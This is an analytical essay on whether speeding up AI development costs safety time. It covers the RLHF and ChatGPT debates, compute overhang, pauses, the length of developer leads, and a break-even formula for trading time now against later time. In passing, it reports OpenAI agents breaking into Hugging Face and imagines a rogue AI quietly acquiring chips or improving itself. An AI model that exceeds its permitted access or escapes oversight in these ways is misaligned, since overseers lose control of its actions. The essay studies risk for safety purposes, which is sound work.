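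Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by the claim, made just after ChatGPT's success, that RLHF mattered so little. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He thought this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. He recalled Christiano answering, before ChatGPT, that if this were true, people who cared about profit would already be working on RLHF.

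Christiano replied that the model underneath ChatGPT was already much better than GPT-3. OpenAI had also made it a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, whereas the older models were for software developers. Most people had not noticed how much language models had improved, so the product went viral. He thought training on examples of good dialogue, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would have noticed the progress by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

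Christiano also objected to how Habryka assigned credit. If RLHF is credited with $10 billion of AI investment, how much should be credited to the existence of OpenAI, the invention of the transformer (the network design behind these models), Microsoft's willingness to invest, or Google's early decision not to scale up its language models? He wrote that all the causes together could account for 100% of the variation in AI investment, and he thought attributions on this scale would add up to vastly more.

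Habryka then guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, and that it could vary by about half from year to year. If products like ChatGPT cause half of that variation, they account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is between 8% and 20% of that. He found that share reasonable for the biggest AI product in years. Another reader thought his total was much too high. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion in a year, each would be paying for about 55,000 people and their equipment, but each company's entire workforce was between 100,000 and 200,000. That reader guessed that the major companies together invested $50 billion.

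Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was counting. He was probably happy to accept an increase of $10 billion on a total of that size, or 2% to 5%, and he partly withdrew the objection about credit. Effect sizes don't have to add up to 100% the way shares of variance do. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

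Christiano and Habryka then disagreed about how many weeks ChatGPT had brought AGI forward. Christiano estimated that 2% to 5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have gained the world one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the money ChatGPT attracted to go more directly into AGI, making it perhaps three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race far worse. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks.

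Participants still disagreed about whether a developer could have had the same success without RLHF. Habryka thought that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had settled this in his favour. It appeared to have had a few months of the next best kind of training, and he called the result "economically unviable". This evidence is suggestive, but it depends on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the model. Another participant supported Habryka's view with the more general point that a technique may hardly change a model's scores on benign tests and still determine whether a company dares to release the model to people who will try to provoke it.

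### "Others would have done it anyway"

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about what would have happened without Christiano. Christiano thought somebody else would probably have tried RLHF. He believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it would help to sell AI. Better evidence would be another RLHF team with no connection to Christiano, but Habryka knew of none. Anthropic had its own RLHF programme, but many of its people had come from OpenAI.

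The Conjecture researchers disputed the general form of Christiano's defence. They argued that markets become efficient only when many well-informed people compete hard, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the frontier of machine learning and those who did faced little commercial pressure. An idea that looked obvious to one researcher could therefore go unused for years. They added that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration in this way, the accelerations would quickly add up.

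A tiny estimate of one person's effect doesn't show that a field or a company did little harm. If a hundred people each bring dangerous AI forward by four days, together they bring it forward by more than a year. Each of them might truthfully say that someone else would have done the work, but this can't be true of the whole group, because if none of them had done it, far fewer people would have been left to take over.

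Still, the number of possible replacements matters, and Christiano had a reasonable case that it was large for RLHF. He considered two other criticisms of his record more serious, that people who cared about safety had helped to train language models in the first place and that he could have waited. Most of the methods he had hoped to build on top of RLHF did not work well on models of GPT-3's size, and he had misjudged the model size they needed by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked in the meantime on ideas they could test on small models.

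### Rivals who have to answer

Competition brings the dangerous date closer when one company's product makes another company release sooner than it had planned. In a comment on *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, one reader guessed that Anthropic's existence over the previous nine months had shortened the timeline by three to five months, mainly because OpenAI had probably released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have. The commenter thought OpenAI had almost no other close competitors in mid-2023, so without Anthropic it could have waited longer before releasing something new. Instead, Anthropic released a model that could take in about 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once, and the commenter thought OpenAI would need to respond with something impressive.

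Karnofsky disagreed. He thought it was a big leap to assume that releasing a product some months early makes transformative AI, meaning AI that profoundly changes society, arrive equally early. He argued that if OpenAI had held back ChatGPT but released GPT-4 when it did, research would have continued and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive. He said investors might need a fixed amount of time to respond after the excitement starts, in which case an early ChatGPT gives them a head start. Or they might respond to how capable the best visible model is, in which case ChatGPT's release date hardly matters. He guessed that the truth was somewhere in between. Karnofsky's wife is Anthropic's president and owns a significant stake in the company, and he did not claim that this left his views unaffected.

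The commenter replied that releasing a product three months sooner would bring the dangerous date forward by more than three months, because the effects compound. Karnofsky did not see how, and he seems to be right about the timing. If the whole field moves to where it would have been three months later, everything after that comes three months early, even if progress speeds up further progress, because that feedback also starts only three months early. Competition can bring the date forward by more than that only if it adds something that would otherwise have come much later or never, such as another company or a permanently larger budget.

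simeon_c had roughly this in mind in a later comment on Claude 3, which Anthropic released in 2024. simeon_c guessed that Claude 3 would bring forward the release of OpenAI's next generation of models by about three months, and tentatively suggested that it would shorten the time to AGI by more than that, because each release draws investment into computing power and everything built on it, and convinces more people that AI is unlike other technologies.

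These estimates are all guesses by people who were already arguing about the answer, and they measure different things:

| Source of the guess | What burned the time | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano, replying to Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Commenter on *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* | Anthropic's existence in the nine months to mid-2023 | 3–5 months |

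Nobody in these exchanges gave an estimate close to the twelve years by which the Metaculus date had moved. But the entries can't simply be added together, because the last one partly double-counts the early release of ChatGPT. Even without that overlap, their sum would not be OpenAI's total, because they leave out most of what the company did, including GPT-3 and GPT-4.

One more company matters less when many are already racing. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* concludes that Anthropic still shortens timelines "at least a little", mostly by pressing OpenAI to release products with less care. Even a company that cares nothing about extinction has reasons to delay a release, such as bugs and security flaws, but it will tolerate more of these if a rival might release first. The discussion takes more seriously the possibility that Anthropic makes the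 remaining time worse without shortening it. A company that openly seeks a lasting advantage through self-improving AI may push other companies and governments into a more hostile race for the same advantage.

### People who take their skills with them

A project also trains the people who work on it, and they can leave. Dario Amodei, who was Christiano's manager at OpenAI in 2017, persuaded him to use real human ratings from the start instead of artificial ones, and later helped found Anthropic. Habryka did not count Anthropic as an independent adopter of RLHF because its staff overlapped with OpenAI's. That overlap also shows how skills spread, since OpenAI had trained people who could then build a second frontier developer.

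*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* judges that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic probably did shorten timelines significantly, more than anything Anthropic adds now by staying in the race. This is plausible because a rival can rediscover a technique in a few months but needs years to learn to run large training projects. A team that starts learning two years early still has that extra experience after everyone else has the technique. Habryka, too, worried more about ChatGPT bringing new organisations into the field than about shorter timelines. None of these writers estimated the effect of training people, which may be larger than some of the effects they did try to estimate.

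### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer can also bring the dangerous date closer without a leak, investor or rival, by using one model to help build the next. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work. The company did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development.

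These two findings are compatible. Suppose Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly while the rest took as long as before. The work would then take 74% of the old time, so research would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half of the work instantly.

But the share of work that AI does is a poor measure of how much time it saves. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called such shares relatively useless, because having AI changes what work a company does. Staff may have a model write a thousand small programs that nobody would have written by hand. AI's share of the work then rises steeply, even if those programs contribute little to the next model. The commenter preferred to ask how much faster the human staff would have to work, or how many more of them the company would need, to have the same effect. Even that comparison is imperfect,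 since people working at several times their normal speed would still need time to write code by hand, and so would choose different work from people using AI.

If AI did make research 1.35 times as fast, a threshold three years away would arrive more than nine months early, provided the speed-up lasted and researchers' labour were the only limit. If half of all progress comes instead from growth in computing power, which AI researchers can't speed up, the threshold would arrive a little over five months early. That is still more than any of the estimates for ChatGPT or for Anthropic's first months of competition. However, Anthropic's 26% doesn't establish that there is a lasting speed-up.

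Outsiders would find this effect hard to notice. The model can have it without harming anyone or even being released to the public, and the only visible result may be that the company finishes its next model some months sooner. Delaying a release can reduce how much investment and competition the model attracts, but it doesn't slow research inside the company if the staff keep using the model.

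## Whether going fast now leaves more time later

Paul Christiano had a second reason for thinking his work at OpenAI had done little harm. In 2023 he told the Conjecture researchers that faster AI progress now tends to slow progress later, so some of the lost time is recovered. He called this a strong bet and thought the open questions were how large the effect is and how much time now is worth compared with time later.

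Suppose the danger threshold is ten years away and a burst of research gives the world next year's AI today. If everything afterwards also happens a year early, the threshold is now nine years away and the whole year is gone. If the threshold turns out to be nine and a half years away, half of the year has come back. The return share, r, is the part of each year burned now that comes back as late time, which is time shortly before the danger threshold, when people can study strong but still manageable systems. If research brings present capability forward by b months and the threshold forward by t months, then r is at most

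1 − t/b.

This is an upper limit because the time can be regained too early to be much use. If the threshold is in 2040 and a chip shortage holds up progress in 2028, people get extra time with the systems of 2028, but they may learn little from them about the systems of 2040.

A 10% improvement that brings every later milestone forward by the same 17 days has a return share (r) of 0. If the next milestone has to wait for a new data centre regardless of the algorithm, r can be as high as 1. The return share can also be negative. The research tool put the field 17 days ahead and also made all later progress 2% faster, which brought a threshold three years away forward by 38 days in total. Its r is therefore 1 − 38/17, or about −1.2, because the faster progress removed another 21 days, more than the 17 lost at the start.

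### Using up the easy progress

Christiano's claim relies on overhang, which is unused room for fast progress, such as idle computing power, unspent money or unexploited ideas. The worry is that somebody will use all of it at once, and AI will go from manageable to dangerous before anyone can react.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander turned this worry into a case for hurrying, which he called the compute argument. Using IQ as a loose measure, he argued that people could probably deal with an AI of IQ 200 but perhaps not one of IQ 1000, so they should want as long as possible between the two. Systems at IQ 200 would be dangerous enough to be worth studying but mostly still on people's side, so they might do some alignment research themselves.

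If researchers work hard now, they will find the easy improvements and come closer to the best possible algorithms. After that, they can only speed up by buying bigger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. A company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs a while to raise $1 billion for the next ones. If terrorists or a rogue AI ordered a billion dollars' worth of chips, someone would probably notice. But if researchers hold back, an IQ 200 system might find the easy improvements by itself and reach IQ 1000 on the computers it already has.

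The argument needs ideas to run out. Suppose that in an ordinary year new ideas contribute six months of progress and bigger computers contribute the other six. A burst of research then doubles the supply of ideas for one year, so the field makes 18 months of progress in 12 and ends the year six months ahead. What happens to the return share depends on the following year:

- If ideas are as plentiful as ever, the field stays six months ahead, and r is 0.
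- If only half the usual ideas turn up, the field makes nine months of progress and ends the year three months ahead, so r is 0.5.
- If the burst used up all of that year's ideas, bigger computers supply six months of progress, the field is back on its old schedule, and r is 1.

Christiano found the middle value very plausible. On his estimate, making AI look a year better now brings the overall date forward by half a year. He reasoned that progress also depends on investors gradually raising their stakes, chips improving, people training for the field, and companies building products. All of these speed up when AI looks more impressive, but they still take time. A student who takes up machine learning because of ChatGPT still needs years to become good at it.

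He also imagined that somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years early. The field might then have reached the level of early 2023 in 2018, and further scaling would have been slower, because researchers would already have made the easy improvements and moved on to bigger training runs. The head start would have shrunk from ten years to five, which again gives a return share of 0.5. The two guesses agree, but he measured neither, and they presumably come from the same intuition.

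### Whether the gap would have closed anyway

The Conjecture researchers listed avoiding overhangs among the dangerous arguments for advancing AI. In the version they criticized, developers should extract as many capabilities as possible from existing systems so that nobody is surprised later. But closing an overhang is itself progress. If a company finds a way in 2026 to get twice as much out of the same chips, that improvement can't surprise anyone in 2030, but only because the world will have had it for four years.

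The benefit of finding an improvement early depends on whether somebody would have found it before the threshold anyway. If so, finding it early replaces a later jump with an earlier one, which may make progress steadier near the threshold. If it might have stayed undiscovered until well after people had learned to align such systems, finding it early is only a loss.

Christiano thought overlooking obvious ideas such as RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting was a particularly bad reason for progress to be slow, because anyone can apply them quickly once they matter. The Conjecture researchers replied that he was treating the field's direction as inevitable. They thought AI could have developed through symbolic methods, or through small networks that each solve part of a problem, and that large general language models became dominant because GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew everyone's attention to scaling.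 In their view, the research behind those two models opened a gap that might otherwise not have existed for a long time.

Both sides can be right about different research. The return share is probably high for a trick that any competent team would find within months of needing it, but probably low for a result that leads an industry to change direction. In the second case it may even be negative, because the industry then builds tools and trains people for the new direction.

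The return share is also low for computing hardware. The compute argument depends on chip supply limiting progress later, but a company can remove that limit by speeding up chip production too. In early 2024 Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, cites this as an example of investors and chip makers reacting to such a sum with disbelief. Had he succeeded, he would have removed the shortage that was supposed to slow later progress and so return the time. Someone who defends fast research on the grounds that computing power will limit it later should want computing power to grow slowly.

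### What happened in other technologies

If overhangs are common, they should appear in the histories of other technologies. Progress would stop for some outside reason, such as a war or a ban, while the technology's main input kept improving. When the obstacle disappeared, progress would quickly catch up to its old trend. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for this pattern in a database of 135 cost and production histories and in 21 case studies of sudden progress, several hundred graphs in all. His short answer was that there are no examples.

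The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war moved industry to more important work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. Once somebody put one in a car, the record rose very fast for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend before stalling again. Few people had money at stake in the record. If more had, somebody might have tried a jet engine sooner.

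Optical cables fit the expected curve much better, since progress followed a trend, paused, and then quickly returned to the trend. But the pause came from the technology itself, because the next generation of cables needed three changes at once, while most earlier generations had needed one. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry elsewhere kept improving. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, so alcohol prices probably did not fall suddenly. People who want looser rules for nuclear power hope to make reactors about ten times cheaper, which would return them to 1960s prices. If they believed in overhang and extended the old trend to the present, they would expect reactors to become a million times cheaper.

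AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and talented people leave a field that has been banned. The inputs a technology depends on may also improve more slowly when a big customer stops buying them. AI is one of the main markets for the processors it runs on, whereas very fast cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines.

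A commenter at AI Impacts objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good objection, and Heninger's point about lost customers answers only part of it, because companies would still buy chips to run their existing models. Participants in the LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considered navies between the world wars. Something a little like overhang may have happened in the American navy, but not in those of the other great powers.

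The search is also weaker evidence about Christiano's half-year than about bans. Clean outside interruptions are rare, so hundreds of graphs contain only a few real tests. A ban can also drive people out of a field, which one company declining to hurry will not do. A member of AI Impacts had earlier reported evidence that bears more directly on Christiano's estimate. If progress follows a trend that depends only on time, a big advance today has no effect on later dates, and r is 1. If advances arrive at random and add up, a big advance brings every later date forward, and r is 0. In data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress, which favours an r near 0. But the work was unpublished, the dataset was small, the statistics were not rigorous, and most of the trends had not begun to level off. The same person's best guess was still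 that Christiano was right about the direction.

### What a pause would give back

A pause adds time before the threshold instead of using it up. If a one-year pause delays the threshold by only nine months because the field later makes up the other three, the return share is a quarter. Anyone who believes the return share is high should therefore expect pauses to delay the threshold only slightly.

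The AI researcher Nora Belrose went further in 2023 and argued that a pause would probably do harm. Alignment researchers make progress by testing ideas on models, and during a pause they could use only models no stronger than GPT-4. She expected the field to return to the theorising of the years before GPT-3, which she thought had mostly failed. She also expected some countries to refuse to take part, and AI to keep improving there.

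Her overhang argument concerns hardware. Most proposals for a pause would stop companies from training stronger models but leave chip makers free to improve their chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could train far stronger models immediately, and Belrose thought nearly all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps of this kind. A gradual end to the pause would help, but she doubted governments would manage one.

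On the same numbers, a short pause is less alarming. Chips improve by 0.4 of a doubling in one year. If effective compute normally doubles every six months, which matches the fourfold yearly growth Carl Shulman assumed, better chips would give back about 2.4 months of a twelve-month pause, a return share of 0.2. But companies might also keep adding computers during the pause. If they enlarged their stock 2.2-fold that year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, that would add 1.14 doublings. Together with better chips, this would give back about nine months, a return share of nearly 0.8.

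Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them, so the truth is likely somewhere between these figures. The calculation shows that a pause works much better if it also stops companies from building new computers. A critic of Belrose objected that she had assumed a temporary pause in some countries, whereas many advocates wanted a pause to last until governments could agree on lasting international rules. If those rules also limited computing power, developers could not use the overhang when the pause ended.

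### How much slack is left in 2026

In April 2023 the final training run of a large language model cost roughly $40 million, and the biggest technology companies were worth about $1 trillion. They could have spent far more on a single model if they had believed in it. Epoch AI estimated that by mid-2025 OpenAI alone had over $15 billion worth of computing power. A company's whole stock of computers isn't comparable with the cost of one training run, but a sudden thousandfold increase now looks out of reach, since a thousand times $15 billion is $15 trillion, about twice what Altman failed to raise.

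Expansion also takes longer as it gets bigger. Epoch AI made these rough estimates of the delay between planning an expansion and using it:

| What the developer needs | Investment in computing | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rented processors | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own processors | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
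| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase therefore adds about a year. If OpenAI's stock of computers kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would be worth a trillion dollars in about 2030. Epoch AI expected the delays to push this back to about 2035. Without the delays, the stock would be worth $300 billion in 2029, so somebody would have had to start work on the chip factories by early 2025.

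Data centres also need power, and the largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Meta expects to finish Hyperion, a data centre that will need more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030. But a company in enough of a hurry can build faster. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Epoch AI says the slowdown could be smaller than it estimates, especially if a government paid for faster work or if AI and robots sped up construction.

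In 2025 developers still had one quick way to go faster, which was to give training a larger share of the computers they already owned. Epoch AI thought this could let the computing power used for training keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years. If so, developers will have no more computers to shift to training by 2026 or 2027, and growth will have to slow to the rate at which they can build new capacity.

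This helps the compute argument, but long delays don't by themselves leave more time later. If a data centre takes two years to build and the excitement over ChatGPT made a company start a year early, the data centre also opens a year early. There is more time later only to the extent that the excitement did not make construction start earlier. Holden Karnofsky had raised the same uncertainty about how investors responded to ChatGPT.

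Unexploited ideas are much harder to count than money or power stations. If undiscovered algorithms could do the same work with a tenth of the computing power, the overhang equals about 20 months of progress at Shulman's fourfold yearly growth. If they could do it with a thousandth, it equals five years. Estimates of how much more efficient algorithms can become are too uncertain to rule out either possibility, and a developer could use such an improvement without building anything.

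The reasoning models of 2024 show that a new idea can allow progress that nobody had accounted for. Epoch AI finds that since the first of them appeared in September 2024, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 standard AI tests, has risen steadily by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. If the rush after ChatGPT had used up most of the easy progress, the rise should have started to slow. Perhaps growing budgets have hidden a shortage of ideas, and progress will slow when construction can no longer keep up. But the slowdown that was supposed to make up for the haste of 2023 has not appeared on the index.

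### Saving a lead for the end

A developer's lead, meaning how many weeks or months it is ahead of the next developer, might also make up for time lost by going fast now. In what Alexander calls the race argument, "the good people", usually the people making the argument, are ahead of rivals they trust less. He supposes the lead is two years. Pausing for those two years now would give alignment researchers two more years with harmless chatbots, while pausing in five or ten years, just before dangerous systems appear, would give them two years to study how to keep advanced AI from making superweapons. On this argument, the good people should go at full speed until then to keep their lead.

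The trade-off arises because a developer can use its lead only once. If a leader two years ahead stops for two years now, its rivals catch up. If it stops again ten years later, a rival will pass it and cross the threshold without any delay. A leader that makes progress faster than its rivals can build a new lead, but slowly. At 10% faster, it gains about five weeks a year.

This applies to a company that slows down alone. A measure that slows everyone equally, such as a higher price for computing power, leaves the lead intact, and a government that has slowed AI once may find it easier to do so again. A ban on only the largest training runs shrinks the lead, because it stops the companies at the front while those behind catch up. So the race argument is a good reason for a careful leader not to use up its lead by pausing alone in a safe period, but not a reason to oppose slowing the whole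 field.

This argument for speed is also weaker than it looks. A developer needs to stay ahead of its rivals, and it gains nothing if they speed up along with it. If a developer brings everyone's progress forward by a year and ends up seven weeks ahead, spending the whole lead on safety gives back only 7 of those 52 weeks, a return share of 0.13. If it ends up level with its rivals, the return share is 0.

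### How long leads last

Alexander doubted that anyone could keep a lead. DeepMind was the first big AI company, and OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then published its GPT models, and within months Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. After OpenAI released DALL-E, which makes images from text, little-known start-ups offered Stable Diffusion and Midjourney only a few months later. He concluded that this research had moved everyone forward together.

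GPT-4 soon seemed to prove him wrong. It ranked first on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the top place by June 2026. Those 17 models held the top place for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

| Model | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 |
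| o1 | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 58 |

The median makes companies' leads look somewhat shorter than they were. Epoch AI measures each model's lead separately, but sometimes the next leader is from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini was replaced by its o1, and together they kept the company in front for 194 days. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. It says several leads would lengthen moderately if it required a clear difference.

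The index also covers only models that outsiders can test. A company might have a much stronger model that it has not released, which would make its real lead longer than the public one, but its rivals might have one too. Companies would not know about each other's unreleased models, so a company near the threshold would not know how far ahead it was when deciding how long it could wait.

Less well-placed competitors are further behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 points, which an open developer improving by 14 points a year would take nearly seven months to close. The two figures differ because the four months measure how long ago closed models were at the open models' present level, and the frontier has not moved at a constant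 speed. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

### What seven weeks could pay for

A developer with a typical lead could stop for 49 days before a rival caught up. That is plenty of time for a short review, like the 24-hour one Anthropic held before giving its staff Claude Mythos Preview, but harder work takes longer. OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion that Astra had Critical cybersecurity capability. At that pace, a developer would use up about half its lead before it was sure its model was dangerous. Anthropic delayed the start of a training run by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. A developer that spent that long on each of these steps, one after the other, would lose its lead before it had fixed anything in the model.

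It would also have little time for unexpected problems. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in had been visible in OpenAI's research environment for more than two months beforehand, longer than the whole lead.

A developer can make a lead last longer by slowing down instead of stopping. If it works at a fraction f of its rivals' speed, a lead of L weeks lasts L/(1 − f) weeks. At half speed, a seven-week lead lasts 14 weeks, and at three-quarters speed it lasts 28. Researchers have longer to work with models near the threshold, although the developer gives up as much progress as it would by stopping. This would suit research that needs many small experiments better than a sudden emergency, when the developer has to stop at once.

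Seven weeks is also a small difference in capability. At 14 points a year, it comes to about 1.9 points on the index, while Epoch AI's margin of error for GPT-5 runs from about 147 to 156, so the leader might not be able to tell that it was leading. If a rival is a fixed amount of capability behind, faster progress shortens the lead in time. If AI doubled the pace of research near the threshold, the rival would cover those 1.9 points in three and a half weeks. Safety researchers might work faster too, but training runs and outside reviews would still take up part of that time.

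The leading American companies could get more time by slowing down together. Their leads over each other would no longer matter, and they could use their lead over everyone else. That lead is about four months over open-weight models and seven over Chinese models, two groups that overlap because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. Even four months is more than twice the typical lead of a single model, and no company would have to speed up first to get it.

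## What time near the end is worth

The value ratio, v, is the value for safety of a year of late time divided by that of a year now. If v is 2, six months of late time make up for a year lost today. If a developer hurries for a year and gains only seven weeks of late time, v must be at least about 7.4 for those weeks to make up for the lost year.

People who argue about slowing AI often call late time "crunch time" and consider it more valuable than earlier time. They are probably right that it is more valuable, but the size of v depends a lot on what the time is used for.

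### Why a late year may be worth more

Near the threshold, researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Most of the methods Christiano hoped to build on top of RLHF failed on models of GPT-3's size, and extra effort in 2019 could have done little to change that. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company could build a test that provoked similar behaviour and run it on the next model. Researchers in 2019 could imagine such a failure, but they had no model capable of it.

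Stronger models can also do some of the research, such as writing the code for an experiment, reading thousands of transcripts, or attacking another model's safeguards overnight. If this triples what a safety researcher gets done in a year, it triples v, although the same models will also speed up the work that brings the threshold closer.

Choosing what to work on also becomes easier. Suppose five kinds of AI system look equally likely to become dangerous, and safety work on one is useless for the others. Researchers who don't know which kind it will be can expect only a fifth of their work to matter. Once they know, all of it matters, so v is 5 for this reason alone. In practice, much of the work carries over from one kind of system to another, so the true factor is smaller.

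Finally, more people will be worried. Governments that ignored the subject may start to act, and more researchers will work on it. Companies may also be more willing to accept the "alignment tax", the extra expense and delay of making a system safe rather than just making it work. Most of this expense and delay can't come earlier, because companies have to apply the safety methods to the dangerous system itself.

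Christiano expected spending on safety to rise greatly as the risks became more immediate. He thought most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, though he put the average gap at less than tenfold.

### Why it may be worth less than it seems

More researchers don't produce proportionally more results. Newcomers need training, several teams will have the same idea, and everyone will want the same computers and the attention of the same few executives. If results grow with the square root of the number of researchers, a field ten times as large gets only about 3.2 times as much done.

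Some work has to happen in sequence. Suppose a safety method needs six experiments, each taking a year and depending on the result of the last. A field with exactly six years left can finish them, but not if it loses one of those years and gets half a year back near the end, however many people join. Training researchers also takes years, as does negotiating a treaty or setting up a government office that can inspect AI companies. For work like this, a late year may be worth no more than an early one, and may come too late to help.

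People near the threshold will also be in a hurry. They will have to make decisions about one model while the next is in training, perhaps during a public crisis, and the world may be changing faster than they can follow. Many of the advantages of time near the threshold depend on people realising how close it is. If a company's leaders think dangerous systems are five years away when they are five months away, its researchers will still have better models to study, but nobody will see a reason to change priorities, and governments will see no reason for alarm.

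Late time is also worth more to people who have prepared for it. Suppose the world has one ordinary year, worth 1, followed by two late years worth 2 each, for a total of 5. If a developer uses up the ordinary year and half of it is regained as late time, the world has two and a half late years, and the total is still 5. But if researchers would have spent the ordinary year building tools for later, losing it might reduce the value of every late year to 1.8, including the two that were coming anyway, and the total would fall to 4.5.

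### The break-even rule

Christiano combined the return share and the value ratio in a single example. If the world loses one year now and gets back half a year later, and later years are twice as good, it breaks even. In general, burning a year pays only if

r × v > 1.

He offered these figures as a plausible case and did not conclude that faster progress was good.

The example takes for granted that somebody uses the late time for safety. A developer might use it to finish a product, and a government might spend it arguing over which ministry is responsible. The use probability, q, is the chance that developers and governments use late time for safety, and it depends on their incentives. Christiano's rule doesn't include q, but it is easy to add. If wasted late time is worth nothing, burning a year pays only if

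r × v × q > 1.

The year the developer uses up needs no such factor, because the value of a year now is what people actually get out of it, which already reflects the time they waste.

| Case | r | v | q | r × v × q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's example, if people are certain to use the time well | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| The same, with an even chance that they do | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Less time comes back, but it is worth more | 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
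| The same, with late time worth ten times as much | 0.3 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A year of hurry that ends in a seven-week lead | 0.13 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.52 |

In the third case, the late time makes up for only 45% of what the burned year was worth. Even if people were certain to use it well, it would make up for only 90%. But if late time is worth ten times as much as time now, as Christiano thought for most safety work, burning the year is worthwhile even with only a 50% chance that anyone uses the late time well. So two people who agree about everything else can disagree about whether to hurry because they disagree about v, which nobody has measured.

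If r is zero or negative, no value of v can make the trade worthwhile. The rule also counts only time, so it leaves out any direct harm from the research.

### When hurrying stopped paying

Christiano thought that speeding up AI was good on balance until around the time of GPT-3, and bad after that. He thought the world would probably have been better prepared if GPT-3 had arrived in 2010. The Conjecture researchers agreed there was a turning point but placed it around GPT-2.

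The break-even rule implies a turning point of this kind, because v compares the value of a year near the threshold with that of a year now, and it falls as the threshold approaches. Suppose the value of a year for safety doubles every five years until the threshold. Fifteen years before the threshold, v is 8, so with a return share r of 0.5, burning a year gains four times the value it loses. Five years before the threshold, v is 2 and the trade only breaks even, and after that it loses. At the threshold, v is 1, and since r can't be more than 1, hurrying can't gain more than it loses. If r is only 0.3, the turning point comes earlier, a little under nine years before the threshold.

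So the case for hurrying is strongest when the danger is far away. A company that expects to build AGI within a few years can't use this argument for much longer. A company that has labelled its own newest model Critical in cybersecurity probably can't use it at all, because that company is already in the late period or close to it.

Christiano thought it fairly likely that he would later change his mind about 2023, because really good safety work might turn out to have started only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks. In that case, their work in 2023 would have mattered so little that losing some of it was acceptable. He added that if catastrophically risky AI was very near, progress in 2023 could be significantly harmful. Another participant doubted that alarm would lead to safety, since people who learned about AI's risks had sometimes responded by pushing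 capabilities even faster.

### How long to wait before launching

Once a developer has a dangerous system, it also has to decide how long to work on the system before deploying it widely. Several writers have modelled this decision.

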